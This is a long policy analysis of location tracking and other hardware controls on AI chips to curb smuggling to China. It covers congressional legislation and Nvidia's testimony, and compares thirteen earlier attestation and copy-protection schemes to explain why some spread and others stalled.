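Some Chinese companies may not need to move the chips. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said that Chinese developers were reportedly using advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A location check wouldn't catch this remote use. Stopping it requires cloud companies to know their customers, which is the purpose of the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access.

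### Huang before the Senate

Huang testified before Scott's committee on 3 December. The hearing lasted nearly four hours, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. Huang acknowledged to Scott that he thought people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. He said the smuggling happened further down the supply chain, after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer manufacturers, and that he had "great confidence" in Nvidia's own customers.

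Huang (2026) maintained in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them to China. He said this was also true of Megaspeed, but that Nvidia was still investigating. Senators had reason to press him, because a company can honestly trust its customers without having checked them enough.

Huang also said that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling". Mollman and Feldman report that he told senators that not every customer or country would necessarily accept Fleet Intelligence. When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang replied that their users were "not my customers", which made it hard for Nvidia to know who they were.

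These admissions strengthen the case for a law. If only Nvidia insists on tracking, a customer who dislikes it can buy from another American company. A law would also apply to Nvidia's American competitors, so none of them could win business by selling chips without tracking. It wouldn't bind Chinese chip makers, however, and a buyer who refuses American tracking could still turn to them if their chips were good enough.

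### Attaching the bill to the defence budget

The Chip Security Act has a good chance of becoming law mainly because lawmakers have attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to include three measures on chips in the bill. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

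Faisal, drawing on a Bloomberg report, describes what each measure would do:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries.
- The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad.
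- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, including those from the Dutch company ASML.

The first measure makes the second more important. A complete ban on selling the best chips to China raises what buyers there will pay for smuggled ones, so smugglers can spend more on avoiding detection.

In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove a related proposal, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defence bill. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Nvidia and AMD were again asking the administration to soften or remove the chip provisions.

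The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). Negotiators then had to agree on a single text.

Nvidia had softened its public position by the end of November. When it announced the new Fleet Intelligence requirement, it endorsed legislation on remote access and expressed "confidence in Congress" to decide which chips companies could export. It promised only to work with Congress and the administration on smuggling. At the hearing, Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the AI Overwatch Act, accused the company of spending $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill before claiming to support it.

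Shortly before the hearing began, Scott approved adding all three measures to the defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as saying this was the first time he had signalled his support. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, who often opposes Scott, also backed the measures. She wanted every chip that leaves the country "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

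On 5 December the agreement was still only political, because congressional leaders hadn't released the final text of the defence bill and neither chamber had voted on it. Foster was already planning to go further. He told MIT Technology Review that in the new year he would introduce a bill requiring a licence to operate an advanced AI chip. Someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect. That would let Washington block the use of a chip after its sale, which is much closer to what Beijing had accused Nvidia of building.

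## What separated the schemes that spread from those that stalled

There are five possible explanations for why earlier schemes spread: the technology was strong, users benefited, one company had control, people who refused lost something they wanted, or adoption was compulsory. The last may also apply to AI chips, since Congress may force companies to track them. The table compares thirteen cases.

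| Scheme | Who paid | Who benefited | How many had to act | On by default? | Who checked | Cost of refusing | Owner an adversary? | Highest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper phones | US government, a few buyers | Police | Several: agencies, chip and phone makers, buyers | Yes | The receiving phone | Nothing | Yes | Shipped |
| DVD protection | Player makers | Film studios | Many: studios and every player maker | Yes | No remote party; discs needed a licensed key | No Hollywood films | Yes | Enforced, through keys |
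| Broadcast flag | TV makers | Broadcasters, studios | Many: every TV maker | Planned | The TV itself | Planned ban on selling the TV | Yes | None; a court struck it down |
| TPM attestation, to 2012 | PC makers and buyers | Employers, potentially | Many: PC makers, software companies, owners, checkers | Usually not | Almost nobody | Nothing | Depends on the checker | Shipped |
| BitLocker with a TPM | PC owners | PC owners | Few: Microsoft, PC makers, the owner | Not at first | No remote party | Risk of data theft | No | Enabled |
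| iPhone enclave, for unlocking | Apple | Phone owners | One: Apple | Yes | No remote party | More typing | No | Enabled |
| Widevine L1 on phones | Chip and phone makers | Film studios | Several: Google, chip and phone makers, streaming services | Yes | Streaming services | A blurrier film | Yes | Enforced |
| SGX for 4K discs | Intel, PC owners | Film studios | Several: Intel, PC makers, CyberLink | Varied | CyberLink's server | No 4K discs on a PC | Yes | Enforced, then withdrawn |
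| Windows 11's TPM rule | PC makers and buyers | PC owners, Microsoft | Few: Microsoft and PC makers | On new PCs | The installer | No upgrade, eventually no security updates | No | Enabled |
| Secure Boot for Battlefield 6 | Players | EA, honest players | Few: EA, and players with the wrong setting | On most PCs | EA | No game | Yes, if cheating | Enforced |
| Confidential computing | Cloud companies, customers | Cloud companies, customers | Several: chip makers, cloud companies, customers | No | Some customers | Lost business for the cloud company | Yes, except for physical attacks | Relied on |
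| Canon and Nikon kits | Photographers, checkers | News agencies, insurers | Few: the camera maker, photographers, checkers | No | A few organisations | Nothing | Yes | Relied on |
| Content credentials | Camera and phone makers, some photographers | News agencies, readers | Many: camera makers, editors, platforms, readers | On some phones | A few newsrooms | Nothing | Yes | Relied on |

Thirteen cases can't settle which explanation is right. Each of the five explanations can apply or not, which gives 32 possible combinations, so most have no example here. These are also the cases people remember because they succeeded widely or failed in public, so schemes quietly abandoned in a standards committee would be missing. The cases also aren't independent, since EA, for example, could require Secure Boot only because Microsoft had spent years making PC makers ship it.

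Comparing two uses of the same hardware is more informative than comparing different hardware, because the technology stays the same. Companies turned on TPMs for BitLocker but not for attestation, and Intel dropped SGX from PCs while expanding it on servers.

### Broken schemes that spread

Technical strength is the weakest of the five explanations. Studios kept encrypting DVDs after DeCSS, and manufacturers kept licensing HDCP after its master key leaked. According to Unmitigated Risk, researchers spent a decade documenting the gaps in cloud enclaves while adoption continued. The TPM's anonymous attestation was a clever answer to a real privacy problem and was built into millions of chips, but hardly anyone used it. IETF Journal's *Security Protocol Failures* argues that internet security protocols mostly fail for nontechnical reasons.

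Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* borrows an example about used cars to explain why buyers may not reward strong security. A town has 50 good cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones worth $1,000, but only the sellers know which is which. Buyers might offer the average, $1,500, but nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so the price falls to about $1,000. Software buyers can't tell secure products from insecure ones either, so vendors have little reason to spend money on security. Someone choosing between two makes of enclave is in much the same position.

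The photograph schemes and Secret Network are the main exceptions, since they had little left to offer once people doubted the signatures or the enclaves. A break therefore matters more when a scheme provides little else. Its effect may also depend on where the hardware is, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns against assuming that security shown in data centres will carry over to other settings.

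### Who gained, and who only paid

Owners started using Touch ID and BitLocker because they benefited immediately. The TPM offered no such benefit at first. In the Trusted Computing Group's *Reflecting on the TPM*, a veteran of the standard recalls having to "get people to actually try to use it".

A benefit to the device's owner seems to explain why people enable a feature, but not why a remote party would bother to check it. Film DRM gave owners nothing, yet it's in almost every phone and television. The Clipper chip offered encrypted calls and failed because people could get encryption without the key escrow. Android's Protected Confirmation would have protected users too, but developers mostly ignored it.

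The companies that demand a scheme don't always gain from it. Anderson and Moore report that in January 2005 the economist Hal Varian predicted that stronger DRM would help the makers of computer systems more than the music industry. Only three companies were serious suppliers of DRM platforms, so they would have more bargaining power than the record labels. The music industry scoffed, but by the end of the year music publishers were complaining that Apple took too much of the money from online sales.

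Anderson and Moore also compare American and British banks. American banks generally had to refund a disputed card transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks mostly avoided refunds by claiming that their cash machines were secure, so any customer who complained must be mistaken or lying. Yet the British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, because their staff knew nobody would take complaints seriously and became careless.

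Something similar may explain the careless checks on films. If a streaming service accepts an insecure phone, the studio bears much of the loss from a leaked film, but if the service refuses the phone, it loses a subscriber. CyberLink was in the same position with its disc keys. EA has more reason to be strict, because cheats drive away its own players.

### Control by one company

Apple put an enclave in the iPhone without waiting for any other company. Schemes that involve more companies tend to stall over tasks that no one is clearly responsible for. Protocol Labs' *Can Attestation Follow in the Footsteps of TLS?* gives the example of an organisation that runs Nextcloud, a file-sharing program, on a rented server. Someone has to publish the hash that users should expect. It could be Nextcloud's developers, the organisation itself, or a company that packaged the program with extra plug-ins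 and so changed the hash. Protocol Labs thinks that agreeing on who is responsible is probably the most useful next step. Apple avoided this problem with Private Cloud Compute because it develops, packages and runs the software itself.

The gatekeepers whose schemes spread controlled something other companies needed, such as Hollywood's films or Google's app store. The DVD licence bound dozens of competing manufacturers, even though no single company controlled them. Controlling a whole scheme was not enough to make it spread. Nikon made the camera, ran the signing service and issued the certificates, but its scheme still stalled. So did SGX, although Intel designed every part of it.

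According to Anderson and Moore, a company building a new platform tends to neglect security, because security makes work harder for the outside developers it needs. Once the company is dominant, it adds too much security in order to lock its customers in. The cases here fit this pattern only loosely. Microsoft left the TPM optional in 2007 and made it compulsory in 2021, but Windows was already dominant in 2007. Contrary to this pattern, Apple closed the iPhone and Intel restricted SGX developers from the start.

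### Rules from governments and from other companies

The effect of legal compulsion is hard to judge because governments have seldom tried it. Clipper was voluntary, and a court struck down the broadcast flag before manufacturers had to comply. American law made it risky to break DVD encryption but didn't require anyone to build it in. The phone, game and cloud schemes spread without a law requiring them, so a law isn't necessary, but we can learn very little from these cases about whether one would be enough.

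Ozment and Schechter (2006) point out in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* that any mandate can leave some people worse off, even if the technology benefits society overall. Whoever imposes the mandate has to compensate these people or face their resistance. In theory the winners could pay them, but the winners are often millions of people who each gain a little, which makes payment hard to arrange. Microsoft met this resistance from owners of working PCs that didn't meet Windows 11's requirements.

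Private companies can impose mandates too. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, which encrypts web pages and lets a browser check which site it has reached.

### What people did when refusing cost them something

Part of the pattern in the table is true by definition, since every enforced scheme puts people who refuse at a disadvantage. Why people complied or went without still needs explaining.

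The best evidence comes from Battlefield 6, where the share of players with Secure Boot on rose from 62.5 to 92.5 per cent during the open test. EA_Leeuw, an EA community manager, reported the figures in *Battlefield 6*, a post published about a month after the game's launch.

That rise could partly reflect players who gave up. Of every 1,000 players at the start, 375 had Secure Boot off. The share with it on would reach 92.5 per cent if 300 of them turned it on and everyone stayed, or if 324 of them left and nobody changed the setting. EA gave a tank decal to players who turned it on, so at least some did. After the launch, according to the same post, 1.5 per cent of PC players still couldn't activate it. EA wasn't yet enforcing the game's TPM 2.0 requirement.

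Windows 11 spread much more slowly. Complying with EA usually meant changing a setting, whereas many Windows 10 users needed a new computer. The penalty for not switching also took longer to arrive. Microsoft's *Enable TPM 2.0 on your PC* says a Windows 10 PC "will still work" without updates. TechRadar's *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11* (2026) attributes the latest switching mainly to the rising cost of staying on Windows 10.

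A threat fails if people don't much want what they would lose, or can easily get it elsewhere. Owners of new PCs lost the ability to play 4K discs when Intel dropped SGX, and few noticed. Broadcasters threatened to withhold high-definition programmes, but they needed the viewers. Touch ID spread with hardly any threat. Of the five explanations, the threat of losing access best explains why owners comply with checks they don't want, but it doesn't explain how a checker gets into a position to make that threat.

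### Why everyone waited

Anderson and Moore note that a security technology may not be worth adopting until enough people use it, so it never spreads if everyone waits for others to go first. Attestation has this problem on both sides, since owners wait for services to check and services wait for owners to have something they can check.

In a hypothetical example, *x* is the share of devices that can attest and *y* is the share of services that check their attestations.

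- A service gains 10 if all devices can attest and pays 4 to check, so its net gain is 10*x* − 4. It waits until *x* reaches 40 per cent.
- An owner gains 5 if all services check and pays 1 to turn the feature on, so her net gain is 5*y* − 1. She waits until *y* reaches 20 per cent.

If everyone took part, each service would have a net gain of 6 and each owner a net gain of 4. But if only 30 per cent of devices can attest and 10 per cent of services check, each service that checks loses 1 and each participating owner loses 0.5, so both drop out and adoption falls back to zero. The TPM was probably in about this position in 2007.

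The example assumes that each new adopter adds the same gain. Ozment and Schechter prefer to assume that early adopters add more than later ones, which would lower both thresholds.

They also identify a cost that raises the threshold for services. A service that turns away devices without attestation loses their owners' business. If turning everyone away would cost it *L*, its net gain becomes 10*x* − 4 − *L*(1 − *x*), and it should wait until

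*x* = (4 + *L*) / (10 + *L*)

If *L* is 2, because the service only lowers the picture quality, the threshold is 50 per cent. If *L* is 20, because refused customers leave for a competitor, the threshold is 80 per cent. A mild penalty like Netflix's therefore lets a service start checking much earlier.

Unsigned photographs create an especially bad version of this problem. Ozment and Schechter describe it for email, but the same reasoning applies to photographs. An unsigned picture may be fake or may be a real one from an ordinary camera, and the viewer can't tell which. If she accepts unsigned pictures, a forger can leave the signature off, but rejecting them would rule out most real photographs too.

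### Getting past both thresholds

Ozment and Schechter list six ways to start adoption: make the technology compulsory for everyone, make it compulsory for some, bundle it with something useful, introduce it inside organisations first, persuade a group to adopt it together, or subsidise the cost. Most of the schemes that spread used more than one.

Turning the feature on by default removes almost all the effort for owners, so they have no reason to wait for services to start checking for it. If people replace a fifth of their devices each year and every new one has the feature on, the share reaches 40 per cent after two years, and services start to gain from checking. A default also keeps owners from dropping out before then, because switching the feature off takes effort.

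A purchasing rule alone may not persuade services to check machines. Suppose a government department owns 15 per cent of all PCs and buys only machines that can attest. A service that checked would still be worse off, so none would start. The Pentagon's TPM rule had roughly this weakness. But if the department also checks its own machines, every machine on its network can attest and every service there checks, so it benefits even if nobody else adopts the scheme. Ozment and Schechter explain the spread of SSH, a secure way to log in to distant computers, similarly: an organisation that switched got nearly the full benefit immediately. Companies likewise bought their first fax machines to connect their own offices.

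A large buyer can also change what others buy. Microsoft notes that some government and regulated customers require certified TPMs, so manufacturers may have to use only certified ones in their business computers.

A mandate only has to cover one side of the market if the other side responds. Suppose a regulator makes banks check for the feature, and banks are 25 per cent of services. Owners gain 0.25 each by turning the feature on, and once 40 per cent have done so, other services follow. The banks lose money at first, as much as 4 each, so they have good reason to lobby against the rule. Requiring the feature in every device would also work, but it would involve far more people.

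Windows is a reason not to rely too heavily on the example. Microsoft built support for its attestation service into Windows 11 from the start, and about three-quarters of Windows PCs now run Windows 11. That is well past the example's 40 per cent, but banks and shops still don't seem to demand attestations. They may be sensibly waiting for a share closer to 80 per cent, or they may gain much less from checking than the 10 assumed in the example.

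### Two forecasts from 2006

Ozment and Schechter applied their theory to DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's directory of addresses so that a computer can check that an answer is genuine. The US government was planning to require it for some agencies and was funding free software. They expected these measures, along with useful additions bundled in, to be enough for widespread adoption among those who would benefit, though they couldn't say how soon.

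DNSSEC is still far from universal. *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, puts checking at 36 per cent in 2025 and properly linked signatures at only 7 per cent. It attributes this to manual, complicated and error-prone set-up procedures. Automation works in several countries, but .com, which has 42 per cent of all domains, can't use it without approval from ICANN, the body that oversees domain names. According to the Internet Society's *Where Did DNSSEC Go Wrong?*, the economics were unfavourable despite financial incentives and free tools, and the design may also be at fault.

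HTTPS spread much further than Ozment and Schechter had reason to expect in 2006. There were then fewer than 300,000 of the certificates it requires, against 40 million .com domains, and they concluded that the card companies' mandate hadn't pushed it past the tipping point. Certificates cost from $20 to almost $1,000 at the time, but have since become free and easy to get for public sites. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) report in *HTTPS by default* that the share of pages Chrome loaded over HTTPS rose from 30–45 per cent in 2015 to 95–99 per cent around 2020.

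Google tightened Chrome's rules gradually. In 2022 it added an optional warning before any site without HTTPS. In 2025 it announced that it would turn the warning on for more than a billion users of its enhanced protection in April 2026, and for everyone in October 2026. Users can still click through, and in a trial the typical user saw less than one warning a week. Thompson and colleagues say that high adoption of HTTPS made stricter measures possible. Had Google blocked every site without HTTPS in 2015, Chrome's users would have lost more than half of the pages they visited, and many would have changed browser.

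## What the record implies for AI-chip mechanisms

Location checks have the best prospects of the mechanisms proposed for AI chips. They place little burden on honest owners, and Nvidia and the US government can withhold new chips from anyone who refuses the checks. Limits on training would take away something owners want, and making them hard to remove would probably require hardware that no company sells yet. The market for AI chips makes new requirements easier to impose than they were on PCs, but it also gives owners far more reason to cheat.

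### Few sellers and very expensive chips

Dozens of companies had to act before anyone could rely on TPM attestation, but a handful would be enough for AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the supply chain runs through a few companies, such as Nvidia for design and Taiwan's TSMC for manufacturing. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced semiconductors at over 90 per cent in 2023. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips made that year were high-end AI chips, so a rule about them needn't affect phones or PCs.

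AI chips are expensive enough to absorb the cost of a security feature. Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for smuggling, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025 (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). That is about $34,000 a chip, including the servers. A group of shipments to China described in the same article was worth about $31,000 a chip. The $26 Clipper chip made up nearly 3 per cent of the price of a $1,000 phone, but a part costing that much would add less than 0.1 per cent to the price of an AI chip.

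Running location checks would also be cheap by comparison. CSIS estimates that a firmware update would cost under $1 million and that 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Divided among the 100,000 chips that already use Nvidia's tool, the servers would cost $25 to $125 per chip per year. This excludes inspectors and office staff, but even several times as much would be small compared with the price of the chip.

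Designing a leading AI chip costs $500 million or more, and major changes typically take two to three years to develop and test, according to CSIS. Dorsey (2026) argues in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that location checks can avoid most of that delay because advanced chips already contain a root of trust that can prove their identity.

Buyers also need the next generation of chips, which gives Nvidia the kind of power Google had over phone makers. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, cites a report that neoclouds must now give Nvidia lists of their customers before it allocates them chips. Nvidia can also take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule. Neoclouds accept these terms because demand exceeds supply. If supply catches up, Nvidia's power over them will weaken. The government's power to refuse an export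 licence would last longer, but it too depends on buyers having no good alternative to American chips.

### Owners with a fortune at stake

A chip smuggler has more to gain from defeating a location check than almost any pirate had from breaking a film's copy protection. A company hiding 50,000 chips would have about $1.7 billion worth of equipment at stake, while the tools for the TEE.fail attack cost under $1,000. The company might also have a government's help. O'Gara and colleagues think the mechanisms may have to withstand attackers with a state's resources, which the makers of disc players never had to consider.

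Megaspeed's case shows how hard it is to interpret a missing chip. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips. According to Grunewald, Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. A location check couldn't have distinguished chips in a warehouse from chips that smugglers had taken to China and disconnected. The problem remains after a company installs its chips, because the biggest cloud companies rarely run all of theirs at once, as CSIS points out.

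Even honest foreign buyers may distrust an American root of trust. CSIS compares location checks to the Clipper chip and the F-35 fighter jet. It says Clipper prompted European and Asian companies to market alternatives. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have backed away from or reconsidered buying the F-35, partly over American control of its software. CSIS expects chip makers in Europe and Israel to benefit from similar worries. The comparison with Clipper is loose, though, because people could get encryption elsewhere for almost nothing, while a European company would need years, and probably TSMC's factories, to match Nvidia's best chips.

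Chinese chips are the more likely substitute. Huang argues that shielding Chinese chip makers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad", according to Associated Press' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). The same article reports that the Commerce Department has approved the sale of about 880,000 less advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, to Chinese buyers. Yet Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have reached mainland China since the US allowed those sales in December 2025. Beijing's discouragement may explain part of the gap, although the 880,000 also includes AMD chips.

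Grunewald also estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Chinese companies therefore still want Nvidia's chips enough to go to great trouble for them. But many of those chips are untracked, so this demand is poor evidence that they would accept tracked chips.

Countries with few chips of their own have a different worry. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, warns that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative drives people to informal channels and to suppliers outside Western rules. Gomes mainly discusses downloadable AI models, but the argument applies to chips too. Gomes favours hardware checks combined with an international body with a role like that of the UN's nuclear inspectors.

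Chips already in use are a lasting problem for any mechanism that needs new hardware, because anyone planning a forbidden training run would look for older chips that lack it. Suppose that every AI chip sold from 2028 has the new hardware, and that the world's total AI computing power doubles each year. After three years, the new chips would provide seven-eighths of the total, but the remaining eighth would still be as much computing power as the whole world had at the start of 2028, less whatever had worn out.

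### A cloud operator decides whether to turn the check on

A hypothetical neocloud in Malaysia has 10,000 Nvidia chips. The location software is free, but running it takes $300,000 of staff time a year. The software helps the company find faulty chips, which saves it $400,000. Some customers don't want an American company monitoring the machines they rent, and losing them would cost $500,000 in profit.

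Without a mandate, the company's net gain from turning on the check, in millions of dollars a year, is

0.4 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.4

so it leaves the check off. A competitor without such customers would gain $100,000 and turn it on. The volunteers would mostly be companies whose customers have nothing against tracking, which are probably not the ones that investigators most want to watch.

Now suppose Nvidia requires the check. The company hopes to buy 5,000 more chips, which would earn it $20 million a year. If *q* is the chance that Nvidia would really refuse to sell to a company without the check, the gain from turning it on becomes

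20*q* − 0.4

which is positive once *q* exceeds 2 per cent. Honest chips will sometimes fail the check, for example because of a bad connection. If dealing with these false alarms costs another $500,000 a year, *q* has to exceed 4.5 per cent. Either way, even a fairly weak threat works on a company that wants more chips.

A law that covers every American chip designer would also make compliance cheaper. Customers who dislike tracking would have fewer alternatives, so the company might lose $100,000 in profit when they leave instead of $500,000. If we ignore false alarms, the company would then break even on the check without any threat.

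The threat works less well on a smuggler. Suppose the company could make $20 million by selling 2,000 of its chips into China, while running the check honestly on the other 8,000. If investigators caught it, it would lose its new chips, which would have earned $60 million over three years. Leaving aside fines and prison, smuggling pays as long as the chance of getting caught is below a third.

The threat doesn't work on a shell company that never planned to buy again, so someone also has to question unlikely buyers before they receive any chips. In most of the alleged smuggling cases that Grunewald describes, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had a clear use for and received them.

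### What the other mechanisms ask of owners

The other mechanisms would impose more on an honest owner than a location check does, so the earlier cases that resemble them are less encouraging.

| Mechanism | What an honest owner gives up | Closest earlier case | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Some secrecy about where its chips are | Secure Boot for Battlefield 6 | Chips that never report |
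| Signed training reports | Some secrecy about its work | Signed photographs | Work done on chips that the report leaves out |
| Limits on joining chips | The freedom to build large clusters | DVD region codes | No benefit for the owner |
| Offline licences | Certainty that its chips will keep working | DRM on rented films | Fear of a foreign shutdown |
| FlexHEG | Final control over what its chips do | Palladium | New hardware, and agreement among many parties |

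A developer might volunteer signed reports of its training runs to reassure a regulator, as news photographers sign pictures to reassure editors. But the developer could leave some chips out of its reports, so the reports would be of little use until the regulator had a register of nearly every large group of chips.

Chip designers might want to limit connections between gaming chips. According to O'Gara and colleagues, some customers have bought large numbers of these cheap chips and connected them to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms. A limit would push those customers towards the more expensive data-centre chips, much as region codes helped film studios keep their markets separate. Nvidia would have no commercial reason to limit connections between data-centre chips, which sell partly because thousands of them can work together.

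Export rules would also miss most of the chips that a limit on training is meant to control. Gomes cites Epoch AI's finding that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in 2025, and China about 15 per cent. Limiting the largest training runs would therefore require a domestic law that binds American developers, who could lobby against it and sue.

Offline licences would give a regulator the strongest hold over owners. They would work similarly to DRM on rented films, but losing access would do far more harm, because a cloud company whose new licences didn't arrive could lose its business.

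FlexHEG has the same weakness as Palladium, which needed new processors and software before it could help anyone. FlexHEG would have a better chance if companies first bought a simpler version to protect valuable models from theft. Governments could then decide whether to build on that version, instead of paying for everything at the start.

### Lessons from the earlier designs

Operators should get some benefit as soon as they turn a mechanism on. Companies enabled TPMs for disk encryption after years of ignoring attestation. Fleet Intelligence already helps owners look after their equipment, and it might also help them trace stolen chips, which are worth over $30,000 each. CSIS proposes rewarding companies that volunteer for verification with easier access to American technology. That could be worth more than either of Fleet Intelligence's benefits, since a delayed export licence can leave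 an expensive data centre empty.

The results also have to be checked by someone with the money and motive to do it properly. Streaming services kept accepting insecure phones because refusing them would have lost subscribers, and Nvidia would be in a similar position with its customers. Grunewald reports that Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, two of which said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Those two denials may have an innocent explanation, but they are a good reason to have BIS, or an independent body that BIS pays, do the checking.

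CSIS says that BIS has too few staff and tools. It recommends sending more BIS officials to the countries that smugglers use, and presents this as a better investment than building checks into chips. But the two aren't really alternatives, because a failed check is only a lead until an investigator follows it up.

Operators need to plan for revocation before they launch a scheme. Fakes signed by Nikon's camera kept passing verification even after Nikon cancelled its certificates, and AMD can't replace a stolen root secret in its Milan chips. If thieves extract the keys for a whole generation of AI chips, a location scheme has a tolerable fallback, because the chips can keep running while inspectors visit their owners. With offline licences, revoking the stolen keys could shut down honest data centres, so a regulator might hesitate to do it.

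The law should also limit what the mechanism may do. With Clipper, the public had only the government's promise that it wouldn't ban other encryption. According to CSIS, the original Chip Security Act prohibited features that disable a chip without due process, but left features that slow a chip down for later study.

Officials tend to find new uses for access that already exists. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) cites the FBI's 2016 demand that Apple give it access to a terrorism suspect's iPhone. The FBI then paid someone else to break into the phone, so no court settled whether the government could compel Apple to help. The paper proposes letting chips collect only a few critical facts, such as whether a training run has passed a threshold, and not the training data.

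Foreign buyers still have reason to worry, because Congress can amend the law and a firmware update can change how a chip behaves. Letting buyers inspect and refuse updates would reassure them more, but some would then refuse updates that fix security flaws. A compromise would probably have to let a chip without the latest fixes keep working but no longer pass the check.

Outsiders need to be able to examine the design. Clipper's secret algorithm made people suspicious, whereas researchers can test Apple's Private Cloud Compute for themselves. CSIS recommends that NIST, the US standards agency, review any controls with industry and allies before the government requires them. That would help, but NIST also approved Clipper, so experts chosen by the buyers' governments would be more convincing abroad. Nvidia would have to agree to show those experts commercially sensitive designs.

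### Whether catching some smugglers is enough

Dorsey argues that even an imperfect check would be worthwhile because it would make smuggling harder, more expensive and easier to detect. Imperfect protection never kept films off the internet, because one person who cracked a disc could supply the whole world with copies. A smuggler, however, has to get every chip past the check. If investigators catch 30 per cent of illegal shipments, the chance of getting five through in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. In practice smugglers' odds would be better, because they would learn from each success and set up new companies. If someone found a way to fake locations using only software, it could also spread as DeCSS did.

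Partial detection is useful for reducing the number of chips that reach China, but much less useful for preventing a single dangerous training run. A system that accounted for 95 per cent of two million chips would still miss 100,000, enough to do 10²⁶ operations in about a month.

Better tracking would also encourage Chinese companies to rent chips abroad instead, which a location check can't detect. Megaspeed rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and others, a practice Grunewald describes as generally legal at the time. According to Faisal, overseas data centres have needed a US licence since 19 November 2026 to supply Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power, though those already above the limit have until 17 February 2027.

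### Treaties between rivals

Nearly all the evidence from earlier schemes comes from companies selling products, and a treaty between the United States and China would work differently. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" to stop dangerous training runs. It would combine caps on computing, offline licences and fixed groups of chips with a global register of who has the chips. Its models are the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

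The commercial cases are a poor guide to whether governments would adopt such a system, because two governments that feared each other's AI could order their companies to comply. They wouldn't need to offer those companies fleet management or wait for other users to join. The cases are more useful for judging whether the hardware would resist attack. A treaty doesn't make a key harder to extract, and the chip owner's government has better laboratories than those used for TEE.fail. Each side might also insist on its own root of trust, as China did when it built an alternative to the TPM.

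Treaties can also take a long time. Bernabei and colleagues note that seven years passed between the first American proposals for international control of nuclear material, in 1946, and the speech that led to serious talks. Negotiating the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency and bringing it into force took four more. On that timetable, a system proposed in 2027 would start in 2038, several chip generations later. Even allies may be reluctant. France's AI commission complained that President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which included reporting rules for large models, reinforced American dominance.

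Governments could start sooner with checks that don't depend on a secret key, such as counting chips as they leave the factory and again in data centres. Signed reports from the chips could then help inspectors decide where to look. If one side learned to forge the reports, the other would lose some leads but could still send inspectors.
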